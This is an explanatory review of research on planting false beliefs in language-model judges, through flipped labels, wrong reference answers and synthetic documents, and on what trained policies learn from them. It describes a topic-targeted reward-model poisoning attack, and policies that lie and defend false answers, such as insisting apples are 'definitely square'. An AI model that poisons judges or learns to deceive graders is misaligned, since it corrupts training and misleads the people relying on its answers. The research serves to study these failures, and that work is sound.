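# Planting false beliefs in language-model judges, and what models trained against them learn

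## What it means for a judge to hold a false belief

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Developers use judges when a program can't do the grading. A program can run code to see whether it works or compare an arithmetic answer with an answer key, but it has no such test for an essay or travel advice. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, has done very well on tasks that can be checked. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the method does not carry over easily to work whose quality nobody can check directly.

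Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever picks an action in a given situation. Here the situation is a question and the action is an answer. A policy that learns from a judge's grades may also learn from the judge's mistakes. To study this, some researchers pick a false claim, called the planted belief, try to make the judge treat it as true, and then have the judge grade the policy's answers.

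One such claim is that cakes bake at 450 °F (about 230 °C), when the usual temperature is 350 °F (about 175 °C). It comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025), which classes it as "egregious", meaning that it conflicts with basic knowledge.

### From a verdict to a reward

In the simplest case, the judge reads a question and a proposed answer and returns a verdict. Often it also receives a reference answer for comparison. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write this as v = LLM(q, r, c) in *Judging Against the Reference*, where q is the question, r the reference, c the candidate answer and v the verdict, correct or incorrect. A judge without a reference can rely only on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training rather than what is in its prompt.

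A judge's rejection of a true answer is weak evidence of a false belief, because the judge may simply be strict. The verdict is often based on a probability. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ask their judges whether a proposed answer to a trivia question is correct, allow only "Yes" or "No" as a reply, and measure the probability the judge puts on "Yes". They then set a threshold for accepting the answer. One judge gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a probability of 0.96 of being right but rejected it because the threshold was set at 0.98.

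The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. Yue and Vance give the policy a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, a project from the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues used the judge's probability itself as the reward, without a threshold.

In Yue and Vance's version, the policy writes eight answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If two answers give the oven temperature for a cake as 450 °F and six give it as 350 °F, a judge that holds the planted belief gives the first two a reward of 1 and the other six 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then makes the two answers at 450 °F more likely and the six at 350 °F less likely. If all eight gave 350 °F, they would all earn 0 and the policy would learn nothing from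 the verdicts, because reinforcement learning can only select among answers that the policy already produces.

A judge can also shape a policy without reinforcement learning. Developers use the judge to filter a set of existing answers, then train the policy to imitate the ones the judge accepts. Hofstätter and colleagues also did this. Our mistaken judge would keep the recipes at 450 °F and reject the ones at 350 °F. The policy would then be trained on the false answer even if it would never have written it unprompted. The rejected answers are only left out of the training data, so nothing trains the policy to avoid them.

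Most reinforcement learning of this kind includes a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy drifts from the model it started as. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares how probable the policy's answers are now with how probable they were under the starting model. A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty. A high β keeps the policy close to its old answers even where the judge rewards different ones, and when β is zero, only the reward counts.

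Yue and Vance set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.2. When they removed the penalty, between 22% and 94% of their policies' answers on new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge. The weight therefore matters when interpreting any experiment with a planted belief. If a policy still recommends baking at 350 °F after training with a mistaken judge, the reason may just be a high β.

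### Why the error has to be known

When researchers plant a false belief in a judge, they know in advance or can read off the correct answer to every question, the judge's error and the policy's answer. They discover an ordinary judge's mistakes only afterwards, if at all, and any two of those mistakes may have nothing in common.

Suppose a judge believes that a recipe needs an oven at 450 °F, when the correct temperature is 350 °F. After training, a policy that writes 450 °F matches the judge's belief, and one that writes 350 °F matches the truth. A policy that writes 400 °F matches neither, and is more likely to have made its own mistake than to have learned it from the judge. An experimenter who didn't know what the judge believed would count both 400 °F and 450 °F as wrong, and would miss the difference between matching the judge's false belief and being wrong in some other way, which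 is what the experiment is meant to study.

Training with any judge may shift a policy's answers, so researchers also need a clean judge, built the same way as the mistaken one but with correct labels. Hofstätter and colleagues trained both and scored every policy's answers with each, using the clean judge to measure how truthful the answers were and the mistaken one to measure how truthful they would look to an evaluator with the same error.

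### Noise, taste and belief

Many wrong verdicts don't come from a false belief. Some are noise, since a language model can score the same answer differently on two runs. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) divides a grader's error into a systematic part, which is the average error over runs, and the fluctuation around that average. Averaging several independent runs reduces the fluctuation but not the systematic part. A grader with no fluctuation can still be very inaccurate. The exact-match grader in the same paper erred in only one direction, rejecting 48 of 115 correct answers and accepting none of 26 wrong ones.

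Running a judge twice does not expose every kind of noise. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewards a wrong answer whenever a hash (a scrambled number computed from the question and the answer) falls within a fixed 35% of values. The grader gives the same verdict each time it sees the same question and answer, but its verdicts on different wrong answers follow no pattern. Such a grader could always accept 450 °F for a sponge cake and always reject it for a chocolate cake.

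A preference for some form of answer does produce a pattern in a judge's verdicts, but the pattern doesn't depend on what the answer claims. Yue and Vance also tried a grader that rewards long answers. Such a preference can look like a false belief. A judge that favours length may accept three paragraphs recommending 450 °F and reject the bare reply "350 °F", and someone who saw only those two verdicts would conclude that it had a false belief about cakes. Swapping the two numbers and leaving the wording alone would show which it is. If the judge still favours the long answer when it says 350 °F, it has a preference for length.

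A belief concerns what is true, so a judge that holds a false one should give consistent verdicts on every question that depends on it. A judge that wrongly believes the correct baking temperature is 450 °F should accept that figure and reject 350 °F in long and short answers, and in recipes and tables. The belief should also change its verdicts on questions that never mention baking temperature, such as how quickly a bakery's ovens wear out.

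Real errors do not always fit one of these descriptions. At a strict threshold, Yue and Vance's judges accepted right answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia much less often than right answers about present-day ones. That error depends on the content of the question, as an error caused by a false belief would. But no false sentence like "cakes bake at 450 °F" sums it up, so it is better described as a doubt about a kind of question.

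### Five ways of asking about a cake

Slocum and colleagues did not stop at asking their models for the right temperature. They had them write code for a smart oven and a web page with a recipe, estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and find the mistakes in a text that agreed with the false claim. The same approach works for a judge. Suppose researchers have tried to plant the cake belief and then test the judge in five ways, with these (invented) results:

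| What the judge receives | What it does | Temperature it goes by |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question: how hot should the oven be for a cake? | Answers 450 °F | 450 °F |
| A recipe at 350 °F, to grade | Rejects it because the oven is too cool | 450 °F |
| Code for a smart oven with a cake setting of 450 °F, to grade | Accepts it | 450 °F |
| An estimate of a bakery's energy use that assumes ovens at 350 °F, to grade | Accepts the assumption | 350 °F |
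| An article recommending 450 °F, to criticise | Lists the temperature as a mistake | 350 °F |

The belief rate is the share of test responses that act on the planted claim. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

A leak occurs when the judge relies on its earlier knowledge instead of the planted claim. The energy estimate and the criticised article are both leaks, and in both the judge is right about cakes. Leaks are failures only in the sense that the experimenters wanted a judge that was wrong throughout. Because of leaks, a policy graded by this judge will sometimes be rewarded for telling the truth.

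Such leaks occur in practice. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that made the same claim, it could identify the law as false. Lee and colleagues observed judges marking a candidate answer as incorrect even though it plainly matched the reference in the prompt, because the reference contradicted the judge's existing knowledge.

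The 60% figure depends on how responses are counted. Slocum and colleagues leave out responses that don't clearly fit either version. If the verdict on the energy estimate had not indicated any temperature, they would drop it, and the belief rate would be 3 out of 4, or 75%. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a stricter test. It puts the false fact in a marked place in the prompt and counts a response only if the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. If our judge had rejected the recipe by saying that "the provided facts" call for 450 °F, that response would count as a failure, and the rate would drop to 2 out of 5, or 40%. Belief rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each one counted.

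An average also doesn't show which kinds of response the false belief affects. Another judge could have the same 60% belief rate by using 450 °F in six out of ten responses of every kind, including recipes and energy estimates. If its answers are stable, the judge in the table always rewards the false temperature in oven code and never in energy estimates, which is a far more regular pattern that a policy can adapt to.

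### Belief as behaviour

All of this treats belief as something that shows in a model's behavior. When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes a fact, they mean that "it behaves as if it does". Hofstätter and colleagues also distinguish a stated belief, which is the model's answer to a direct question, from a revealed belief, which they infer from a choice. For example, a model that believes bananas contain more potassium than apples should suggest a banana to a man whose doctor wants him to eat more potassium. In the cake example, the answer to the direct question is a stated belief, and the verdict on the oven code is closer to a revealed one.

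The two can differ without one being the real belief and the other a lapse. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have no crisp, easily checked beliefs, only a collection of belief-like tendencies. On that view, the five results in the table are a sample of the judge's tendencies about cakes, and a sixth question might reveal another.

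Defining belief by behaviour leaves open whether the judge believes the claim or is playing the role of someone who does. Slocum and colleagues go beyond counting answers and test how deeply a belief is held. Whether the judge really believes the claim does not affect the reward, because the policy receives only the judge's verdicts. Two judges that grade every answer alike will therefore train it the same way.

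### Ways of planting the error

Researchers have several methods of making a judge wrong:

- They fine-tune the judge on answers with labels of "true" or "false" and flip the labels on one topic, as Hofstätter and colleagues did with fruit.
- They put the false claim, or a wrong reference answer, into the judge's prompt.
- They fine-tune the model on thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that all take the claim for granted, a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).
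- They train a single model on documents about many different false facts, each with its fact in the prompt, so that the model will later act on a new fact placed there; this is Sutradhar and Roger's variant of SDF.
- They set the verdicts by hand, for example by copying a judge's verdicts and editing some of them, as Yue and Vance did.

Slocum and colleagues also tried to edit the claim directly into the part of the network that stores it, with poor results.

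Experimenters can also set the verdicts by hand, choosing which answers earn a reward. Unlike the other methods, this doesn't require giving a model a false belief, and no knowledge stored in a judge's weights can leak into the verdicts. It is therefore the cleanest way to find out what a given pattern of errors teaches a policy, but it cannot show which pattern a judge with a planted belief would produce.

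## A judge trained on flipped labels about fruit

The 2023 fruit experiment by Hofstätter and colleagues is an early case of training a policy with a judge that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The largest model they trained was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. The design is still of interest because flipped labels give a judge a different kind of error from the belief that cakes bake at 450 °F.

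### Two judges that differ on fruit

The experiment starts from MultiRC, a collection of short passages with questions and proposed answers, each answer labeled true or false. In one passage, Emma was eight when she moved to the US, and the question is how old she was. A model can answer from the passage without having to remember anything.

MultiRC has almost no questions about fruit, so Hofstätter and colleagues had GPT-4 write some in the same style. In one example, the passage lists cherries in the rose family with almonds, peaches and apricots, and the question is which family the cherry tree belongs to. They picked fruit partly because what models have already learned about it is mostly true, and popular conspiracy theories were unlikely to interfere.

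They then fine-tuned two judges from Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained the clean judge on correct labels throughout. For the mistaken judge, they flipped only the labels on the generated fruit questions, so "the rose family" would be labeled "false" and a wrong answer such as "the grass family" would be labeled "true".

Other researchers later treated the method as a threat. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that swaps the preferred and rejected answers in a reward model's training data, but only on a topic the attacker chooses.

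### Two ways of training the policy

In the reinforcement learning runs, the policy wrote its own answer to a question about a passage, and the mistaken judge's probability was the reward. The weight of the KL penalty, β, started at 0.05, and the algorithm adjusted it to keep the policy's drift near a fixed target.

Hofstätter and colleagues' imitation runs trained policies on existing answers that the mistaken judge had accepted. GPT-4 had written the fruit answers, including the false ones, so these policies learned from GPT-4's false answers, whereas a policy trained with reinforcement learning had to come up with its own. An appendix describes the imitation data slightly differently, with answers selected by their labels. If so, the imitation runs used the judge's training labels but not the judge itself. GPT-3.5-Turbo was probably trained only by imitation, since OpenAI's fine-tuning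 service did not offer reinforcement learning at the time.

Each of the policy's training sets had roughly 2,400 to 2,700 items. The share of fruit questions, for which the mistaken judge had been trained on flipped labels, was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

### Truthful, and truthful to a mistaken judge

The test set had about 2,800 items, half about fruit and half from the original MultiRC. A policy's truthfulness is the share of its answers that the clean judge accepted. Its apparent truthfulness, which Hofstätter and colleagues call "evaluated truthfulness", is the share that the mistaken judge accepted.

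If both judges had learned their labels perfectly, three simple policies would score as follows:

| What the policy does | Truthfulness (clean judge) | Apparent truthfulness (mistaken judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything truthfully | 100% | 50% |
| Answers falsely on fruit, truthfully elsewhere | 50% | 100% |
| Answers everything falsely | 0% | 50% |

More generally, let f be the share of fruit questions that the policy answers falsely and n the share of other questions that it answers falsely. Its truthfulness is 1 − (f + n)/2 and its apparent truthfulness is 1/2 + (f − n)/2. The mistaken judge's score therefore depends only on f − n, so additional false answers raise it only if they are about fruit.

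The results fit this arithmetic. Apparent truthfulness tended to peak when fruit made up 50% or 75% of the training data. It fell again at 100%, where the policy saw only fruit questions and so could not learn that even the mistaken judge rewards true answers about Emma's age.

Larger models also needed a smaller share of fruit in training to learn the boundary between fruit and other topics. GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, had much higher apparent truthfulness after reinforcement learning with 75% fruit than with 25%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo had similar results at 25%, 50% and 75%. Hofstätter and colleagues also measured the gap between falsehoods about fruit and falsehoods about other topics, and found that larger models were better at confining their falsehoods to fruit. With perfect judges, this gap is the f − n in the formula, so this is the same finding in another form, not additional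 evidence.

### When every training question is about fruit

Policies trained only on fruit questions gave false answers on all topics. Llama2-7B was truthful on 14.83% of the test set and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 13.32%. Half of the test set had nothing to do with fruit, so even if Llama2-7B answered every fruit question falsely, it must also have answered about 70% of the other questions falsely. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure is about 73%.

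The passage makes this spread possible because a policy can contradict any passage it is given. Yue and Vance used closed-book questions, and the wrong answers that a judge rewarded there did not spread beyond the questions used in training.

Hofstätter and colleagues partly reversed the effects of the training by putting two worked examples with truthful answers before the question. One is about a company buying a financial group, and the other is about a hooded figure that calls itself Number 13. Neither mentions fruit. With these examples, the truthfulness of the fully poisoned Llama2-7B rose from 14.83% to 47.65%, and that of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 13.32% to 26.55%. Truthfulness rose on fruit questions too. Both models could evidently still find the right answer in a passage. The examples seemed to have less effect on larger models.

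Hofstätter and colleagues also asked their policies "Are you sure?" and required a yes or no. The smaller models answered roughly at random. Without fruit training, GPT-3.5-Turbo stood by its true answers and took back its false ones. After training on fruit alone, it defended its false answers and took back its true ones on every topic, although nothing in its training had rewarded it for defending an answer. In one exchange, it read that apples are round, answered that they are square, and then confirmed that they are "definitely square". When the researchers showed it a true answer that GPT-4 had written, it withdrew that answer and apologised.

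A general habit of reversing whatever the passage supports would explain both the false answers and the reversed confirmations. The policy could hardly have learned a separate false belief about each subject, because it had never trained on most of the test passages.

Later work has found broader effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, then gave it unrelated questions designed to bring out misaligned behaviour, such as harmful or manipulative advice. When the wrong answers were in mathematics, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong solutions to more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The study didn't use a judge as a source of reward, and it measured misaligned behaviour rather than false answers about a passage, so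 it doesn't replicate the fruit result. But it does make it less surprising that harmless errors on one topic can change a model's behaviour on others.

### A leak in the test set

After training several policies, the team noticed that many of the fruit items GPT-4 had written were nearly identical. Some test items closely resembled training items, so a policy could do well on them from memory. This data leakage is unrelated to a leak in a judge's planted belief.

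To repair the test set, the team wrote new fruit questions by hand, none of which appeared in the training data. GPT-4 expanded each question into a full item, and the team ran the evaluations again. One member checked 100 items with true answers and 100 with false ones. Of the true items, 98% were relevant, 95% had correct labels and 96% had an unambiguous answer in the passage. For the false items, the figures were 94%, 98% and 83%. The team also converted every passage and question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, grouped these lists into 20 clusters and looked through the clusters for duplicates.

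They left the training set as it was, so the policies still saw near-copies of the same items several times. This affects the comparison between policies less than the leakage did, but it narrows the range of fruit questions behind the results. The 83% figure matters more for the scores themselves, because neither judge's verdict shows whether an answer was truthful if the passage doesn't settle the question.

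### Stated, revealed and accepted belief

Hofstätter and colleagues wanted to show that their policies were lying, so they needed an account of what a policy believes. They used stated belief (the answer to a direct question), revealed belief (inferred from a choice), and accepted belief. A model accepts a claim if it acts as though it observes the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false.

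In this experiment, "observing" a claim means having it in the passage. A model is defined as lying when its stated belief is false and conflicts with its revealed or accepted belief.

The test for accepted belief is to change the passage and see what happens to the answer. Take the question of what shape apples are:

| Answer when the passage says "round" | Answer when the passage says "square" | Verdict |
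|---|---|---|
| Round | Square | Honest |
| Round | Round | Behaviour doesn't settle it |
| Square | Square | Behaviour doesn't settle it |
| Square | Round | Lying |

The reasoning behind the last row is that a policy can keep contradicting the passage only if it takes in its content. Hofstätter and colleagues found many such cases, in models as small as GPT-Neo-1.3B, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal and give no count.

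The main example concerns potassium. After training with fruit data, GPT-3.5-Turbo is told that apples have low potassium and asked whether they have high potassium. It answers yes. When told that apples have high potassium and asked whether they have low potassium, it answers no, adding that apples "are not a good source of potassium".

The example is weaker than it looks. In the second case, "no" is the right answer according to the passage, because apples with high potassium don't have low potassium. Only the added reason contradicts the passage. If we consider just the yes and the no, the policy implied both times that apples are high in potassium, so its answers don't show whether it was lying. It reversed itself, and counts as lying, only if we go by the added reason. The researchers also changed the question along with the passage. There would be much less doubt if they had asked "Do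 apples have high potassium?" both times.

GPT-3.5-Turbo called bananas green whether the passage described them as yellow or green, so its accepted belief was undefined, and Hofstätter and colleagues tested its revealed belief instead. They asked it to choose between a banana and an apple as something to paint with a young girl who loves fruit and whose favourite colour is yellow. It suggested the apple, as if bananas were not yellow. When they asked what would add "a splash of yellow life" to a still life, though, it suggested the banana.

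By their definition, the policy was lying about bananas according to the second choice but not according to the first. They had argued that larger models hold the same belief across scenarios, but here the two choices suggest different beliefs. The choices are also imperfect evidence, since some apples are yellow and a policy that habitually answers fruit questions wrongly might choose the wrong fruit for that reason alone. A policy's falsehoods can also be read as something other than lies or sincere errors.

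Researchers have since found better ways to compare what a model states with what it does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the patient. If the stated probability included all the model's information about the diagnosis, the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, so the stated probabilities left something out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This method needs many cases and a measure of the gap, whereas the banana example has two choices that point in opposite directions.

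Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that a person can reasonably accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance differs from belief. For example, a lawyer may take a client's innocence for granted in court and doubt it at home. A policy that answers "round" or "square" depending on the passage may likewise accept each claim only while answering that question, without any lasting belief about apples.

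### What the flipped labels teach

The same point applies to the mistaken judge. Each label in its training data depends on what a passage supports, so the most direct lesson of the flipped labels is to accept answers about fruit that contradict the passage. If the passage says that apples are round, the judge should reject "round" and accept "square", "triangular" and "flat". If another passage says that apples are square, it should accept "round".

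A judge with the cake belief has one wrong answer, 450 °F, for every recipe, while the fruit judge may pass any false answer about cherries, whether the policy learned to give it or misread the passage. The researchers therefore can't tell from the content of a false answer whether the policy learned it from the judge or made its own mistake. This also complicates the comparison between model sizes, because a small model that reads badly will be wrong about Emma as well as about cherries, and so will look less targeted.

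The labels may even teach the rule "say something false about fruit" instead of "contradict the passage". Most of GPT-4's fruit passages were true, so an answer that contradicted the passage was usually false too, and the two rules would earn nearly the same labels. The policy's behaviour on bananas fits "say something false about fruit" better. When the passage said that bananas were green, the answer "green" agreed with the passage but was false of ordinary ripe bananas. Training on a set of fruit passages with false claims would have separated the two rules, but the post describes no such set.

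Wrong labels don't have to be flipped versions of the true ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately avoided simple reversals when they fine-tuned models, including Llama-2 7B, to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In their addition task, the model has to say whether a proposed sum is correct, and the wrong label "true" goes to the sum whose first digit is one too high. For 36 + 21, a model that has learned this error accepts 67 and rejects every other answer, including the correct 57. The error is so specific that if a policy trained against this judge began to write 67, we could tell it had learned to do so from the judge.

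Their results also suggest that a judge may still represent the right answer after such training. They fitted probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, on prompts where the model answered truthfully. On the "Bob" prompts, the best probe recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts. The models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. A judge with flipped labels even more clearly needs the right answer, because it can't reliably reject "the rose family" without working out that this is the answer in the passage.

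### Does the judge believe anything about apples?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The criteria were written for internal representations, but coherence is also a useful test of the fruit judge's verdicts. A judge that follows the flipped labels accepts that apples are square, then that they are triangular, and, after the passage changes, that they are round. No single claim about apples fits all three verdicts. The relation between the answer and the passage stays constant, so the judge is more accurately described as following a reversed rule on one topic than as holding a false belief.

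The judge might still have acquired some false beliefs. Many of GPT-4's items were similar, and a judge that repeatedly saw the same false answer labeled "true" could have learned to accept it even without a passage. Testing this would require asking the judge about cherries without a passage and checking whether it preferred the grass family to the rose family.

Hofstätter and colleagues report no such test. They give no accuracy figure for either judge and no results for either on reworded questions, so nobody can calculate a belief rate. They measured consistency only in models as released, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. One test used ten questions in several wordings, and another used twelve claims with ten scenarios each. GPT-4 was consistent more than 90% of the time with worked examples and extra reasoning, while the base version of GPT-3's largest model, davinci, did no better than chance.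 We can't infer from these results how consistent a fine-tuned Llama2-7B would be.

More recent work confirms that consistency depends heavily on the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, checks whether a model's beliefs hold across related questions, and larger models pass more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put each of their cases to a model in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, plain decisions and bets. They inferred the model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put the responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. The fruit judge could be tested in a similar way, by inferring from half of the wordings how strongly it accepts "square" and checking whether that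 predicts its verdicts on the other half.

The wordings would need to include some on which the possible rules give different verdicts. With a passage that says apples are round, the judge should reject "They are round" and accept "They are not round". It should also reject "yes" when the question is "Are apples round?" and accept it when the question is "Are apples square?". A judge that had only learned to distrust words copied from the passage would get some of these wrong. Passages about tomatoes, apple pie or the computer company Apple would show what the judge counts as fruit, which the labels don't specify.

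Even a judge that passed the test on every wording might keep its old knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned models to give wrong answers, and the models gave them, but on multiple-choice questions they still put more probability on the true answers. Results from a probe of the models' internal activity were more mixed, since falsehoods of the trained kind became harder to tell from truths. A judge that grades by probability could therefore show a different belief from one that writes out its verdict. The judge in the reinforcement learning runs graded by probability.

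The lack of an accuracy figure is a problem for the clean judge too. That judge supplied every truthfulness score in the experiment, including the 14.83% and the 13.32%, but it was a fine-tuned Llama2-7B and could misread a passage. It is not a fully independent gold standard, because it shares its starting model and most of its training data with the mistaken judge. Where both judges misread the same passage about Emma, both scores are wrong in the same direction, and comparing them can't reveal the error.

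## Judges given a wrong reference answer in the prompt

The easiest way to make a judge wrong is to put a wrong reference answer in its prompt. This takes one edited line, whereas the fruit judge required a fine-tuning run. The same judge can then grade the same answers with the right reference and the wrong one, which gives the accuracy figures that the fruit experiment lacks.

Lee and colleagues made this comparison in January 2026 with thirteen judges, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.

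### Swapping the reference

Lee and colleagues took their questions from four sets: about 1,000 each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), PopQA (facts about particular people, places and works) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA (questions whose answers may change over time).

Lee and colleagues replaced each correct reference with a wrong one in two ways. A random swap used an unrelated answer, such as 126 for the number of University of California campuses (there are 10), or the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might make, such as saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges agreed with it when asked, so the new reference conflicted with every judge's own knowledge.

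GPT-4o then wrote candidate answers for the judges to grade, one stating the original answer and one stating the swapped answer. Two references and two candidates make four pairings:

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 campuses (correct) | "There are 10" | Correct |
| 10 campuses (correct) | "There are 126" | Incorrect |
| 126 campuses (wrong) | "There are 10" | Incorrect |
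| 126 campuses (wrong) | "There are 126" | Correct |

A judge's accuracy with original references is its average over the first two rows, and its accuracy with swapped references is its average over the last two. The accuracy gap is the difference:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that only compares the candidate with the reference has a gap of 0. A judge that ignores the reference and grades from perfect knowledge gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong, for a gap of 100 percentage points.

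### Strong and weak judges

On SciQ, the judges' results differ enormously:

| Judge | Accuracy, correct reference | Accuracy, random wrong reference | Gap | Gap, plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 60 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 14 | 3 |
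| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2 | 1 |

Swapping the correct reference for a plausible wrong answer lowers a judge's accuracy far less than swapping in a random one. However, some of the small drops make the judge look more robust than it is. Even with a correct reference, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the plausible wrong answer only 46.5% of the time, so its accuracy had less room to drop.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists across model scale. Their results support this for models that don't reason at length before answering. With random swaps on SciQ, Qwen-2.5-72B was right 35.1% of the time and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B 57.2%. But the last two rows of the table don't fit the conclusion well. Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% without thinking and 85.2% with it, and GPT-5's gap stayed at about 3 points or less on all four question sets. Reasoning alone can't explain this, since the 4B thinking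 model did hardly better than its counterpart without thinking (54.7%). Avoiding the problem seems to take a capable model that is also trained to reason. GPT-5 is from 2025, so a wrong reference may work more dependably with today's strongest judges than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

### Rejecting the answer in the reference

The average over the two swapped pairings doesn't show which pairing the errors come from. On SciQ with random swaps, ten of the thirteen judges accepted the candidate in the last row of the pairing table less than half the time, even though that row should be the easiest because the candidate repeats the reference. The exceptions were GPT-5 and the two thinking models.

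This matters for training. The next table converts the accuracy figures into acceptance rates, on the assumption that a judge that fails to reject the true answer has accepted it. (The grading prompt also allows "not attempted", a verdict that fits none of these candidates.)

| Judge, given a random wrong reference (SciQ) | Accepts the false answer in the reference | Accepts the true answer | Difference |
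|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | −27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 92.7% | 76.0% | +16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | +90.6 |

GPT-4o rejects nearly every answer. It rejects the true answer because it doesn't match the wrong reference, and the answer that matches because it isn't true. The small thinking model accepts an answer if it is true or if it matches the reference. Both judges are right about half the time, so accuracy alone doesn't show that GPT-4o is far too strict and the small thinking model far too lenient.

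Lee and colleagues did not train a policy, but their accuracy figures can be used to estimate roughly what each judge would reward. Suppose the policy writes only the true answer or the one in the wrong reference. If A is the judge's accuracy with swapped references, as a fraction, the false answer's acceptance rate minus the true answer's is 2A − 1 on average. At an accuracy of 50%, the false answer has no advantage. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy is well below 50%, so a policy trained with it would on average get more reward for the true answer, in an experiment meant to reward the false one. On any single question, the judge may still favour the false answer, the true one or neither.

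### What the judge already knows

Judges follow some wrong references less reliably than others. When the answer was a person, Lee and colleagues replaced it with either a famous or an obscure name. Famous names, such as Dwayne Johnson for the lead in the film about the Elephant Man, produced larger gaps, probably because the judge's training data contains more about famous people that contradicts the reference. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, on which a model's training data may be sparse or out of date.

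Another test took questions that a judge answered differently from the correct reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. For example, GPT-4o gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, where the answer key had "separationism". Such a reference is wrong according to the key, but the judge can follow it without setting aside its own answer. Based on all their tests, Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges' reliance on parametric knowledge.

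The cake belief may be hard to plant with a wrong reference, because the usual oven temperature is a stable, familiar fact, and judges are likely to resist wrong references on such facts. References work best where the judge has little knowledge of its own, and can be very effective there. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human graders on mathematics, reasoning and finance questions. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with the humans was 0.21 without a reference and 0.67 with a correct one written by a person (1 would be perfect agreement). So GPT-4o could set aside its own mistaken answer. But unlike the bare name "Bing Russell", these references included worked steps, which give a judge some reason to change its verdict.

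Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

### Firmer instructions and reasoning aloud

The judges may not have understood that the reference was final. Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o by explicitly telling it to grade only by the reference, even where the reference differed from the model's own knowledge. On SciQ with random swaps, this instruction reduced the gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Worked examples that included false references left the gap almost unchanged at 49.2 points, and a grading prompt from earlier research widened it to 74.3.

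Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict widened the gap for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA from 10.9 to 2.3. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the judge rely more on its prior knowledge when that knowledge conflicts strongly with the reference answer. PopQA is an exception, because reasoning also narrowed its gap for random swaps, from 27.1 to 15.7. Taking a majority vote over several reasoned verdicts left the SciQ gap almost unchanged at 65.4, which suggests that the error is systematic rather than random.

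Lee and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 random-swap cases that it had judged correctly under the standard prompt but got wrong when it reasoned. It overrode the reference in all 50. In the *Jungle Book* case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and it marked "Bing Russell" wrong. These cases show how the judge goes wrong, but they don't measure how often it does, because they were selected for their failures.

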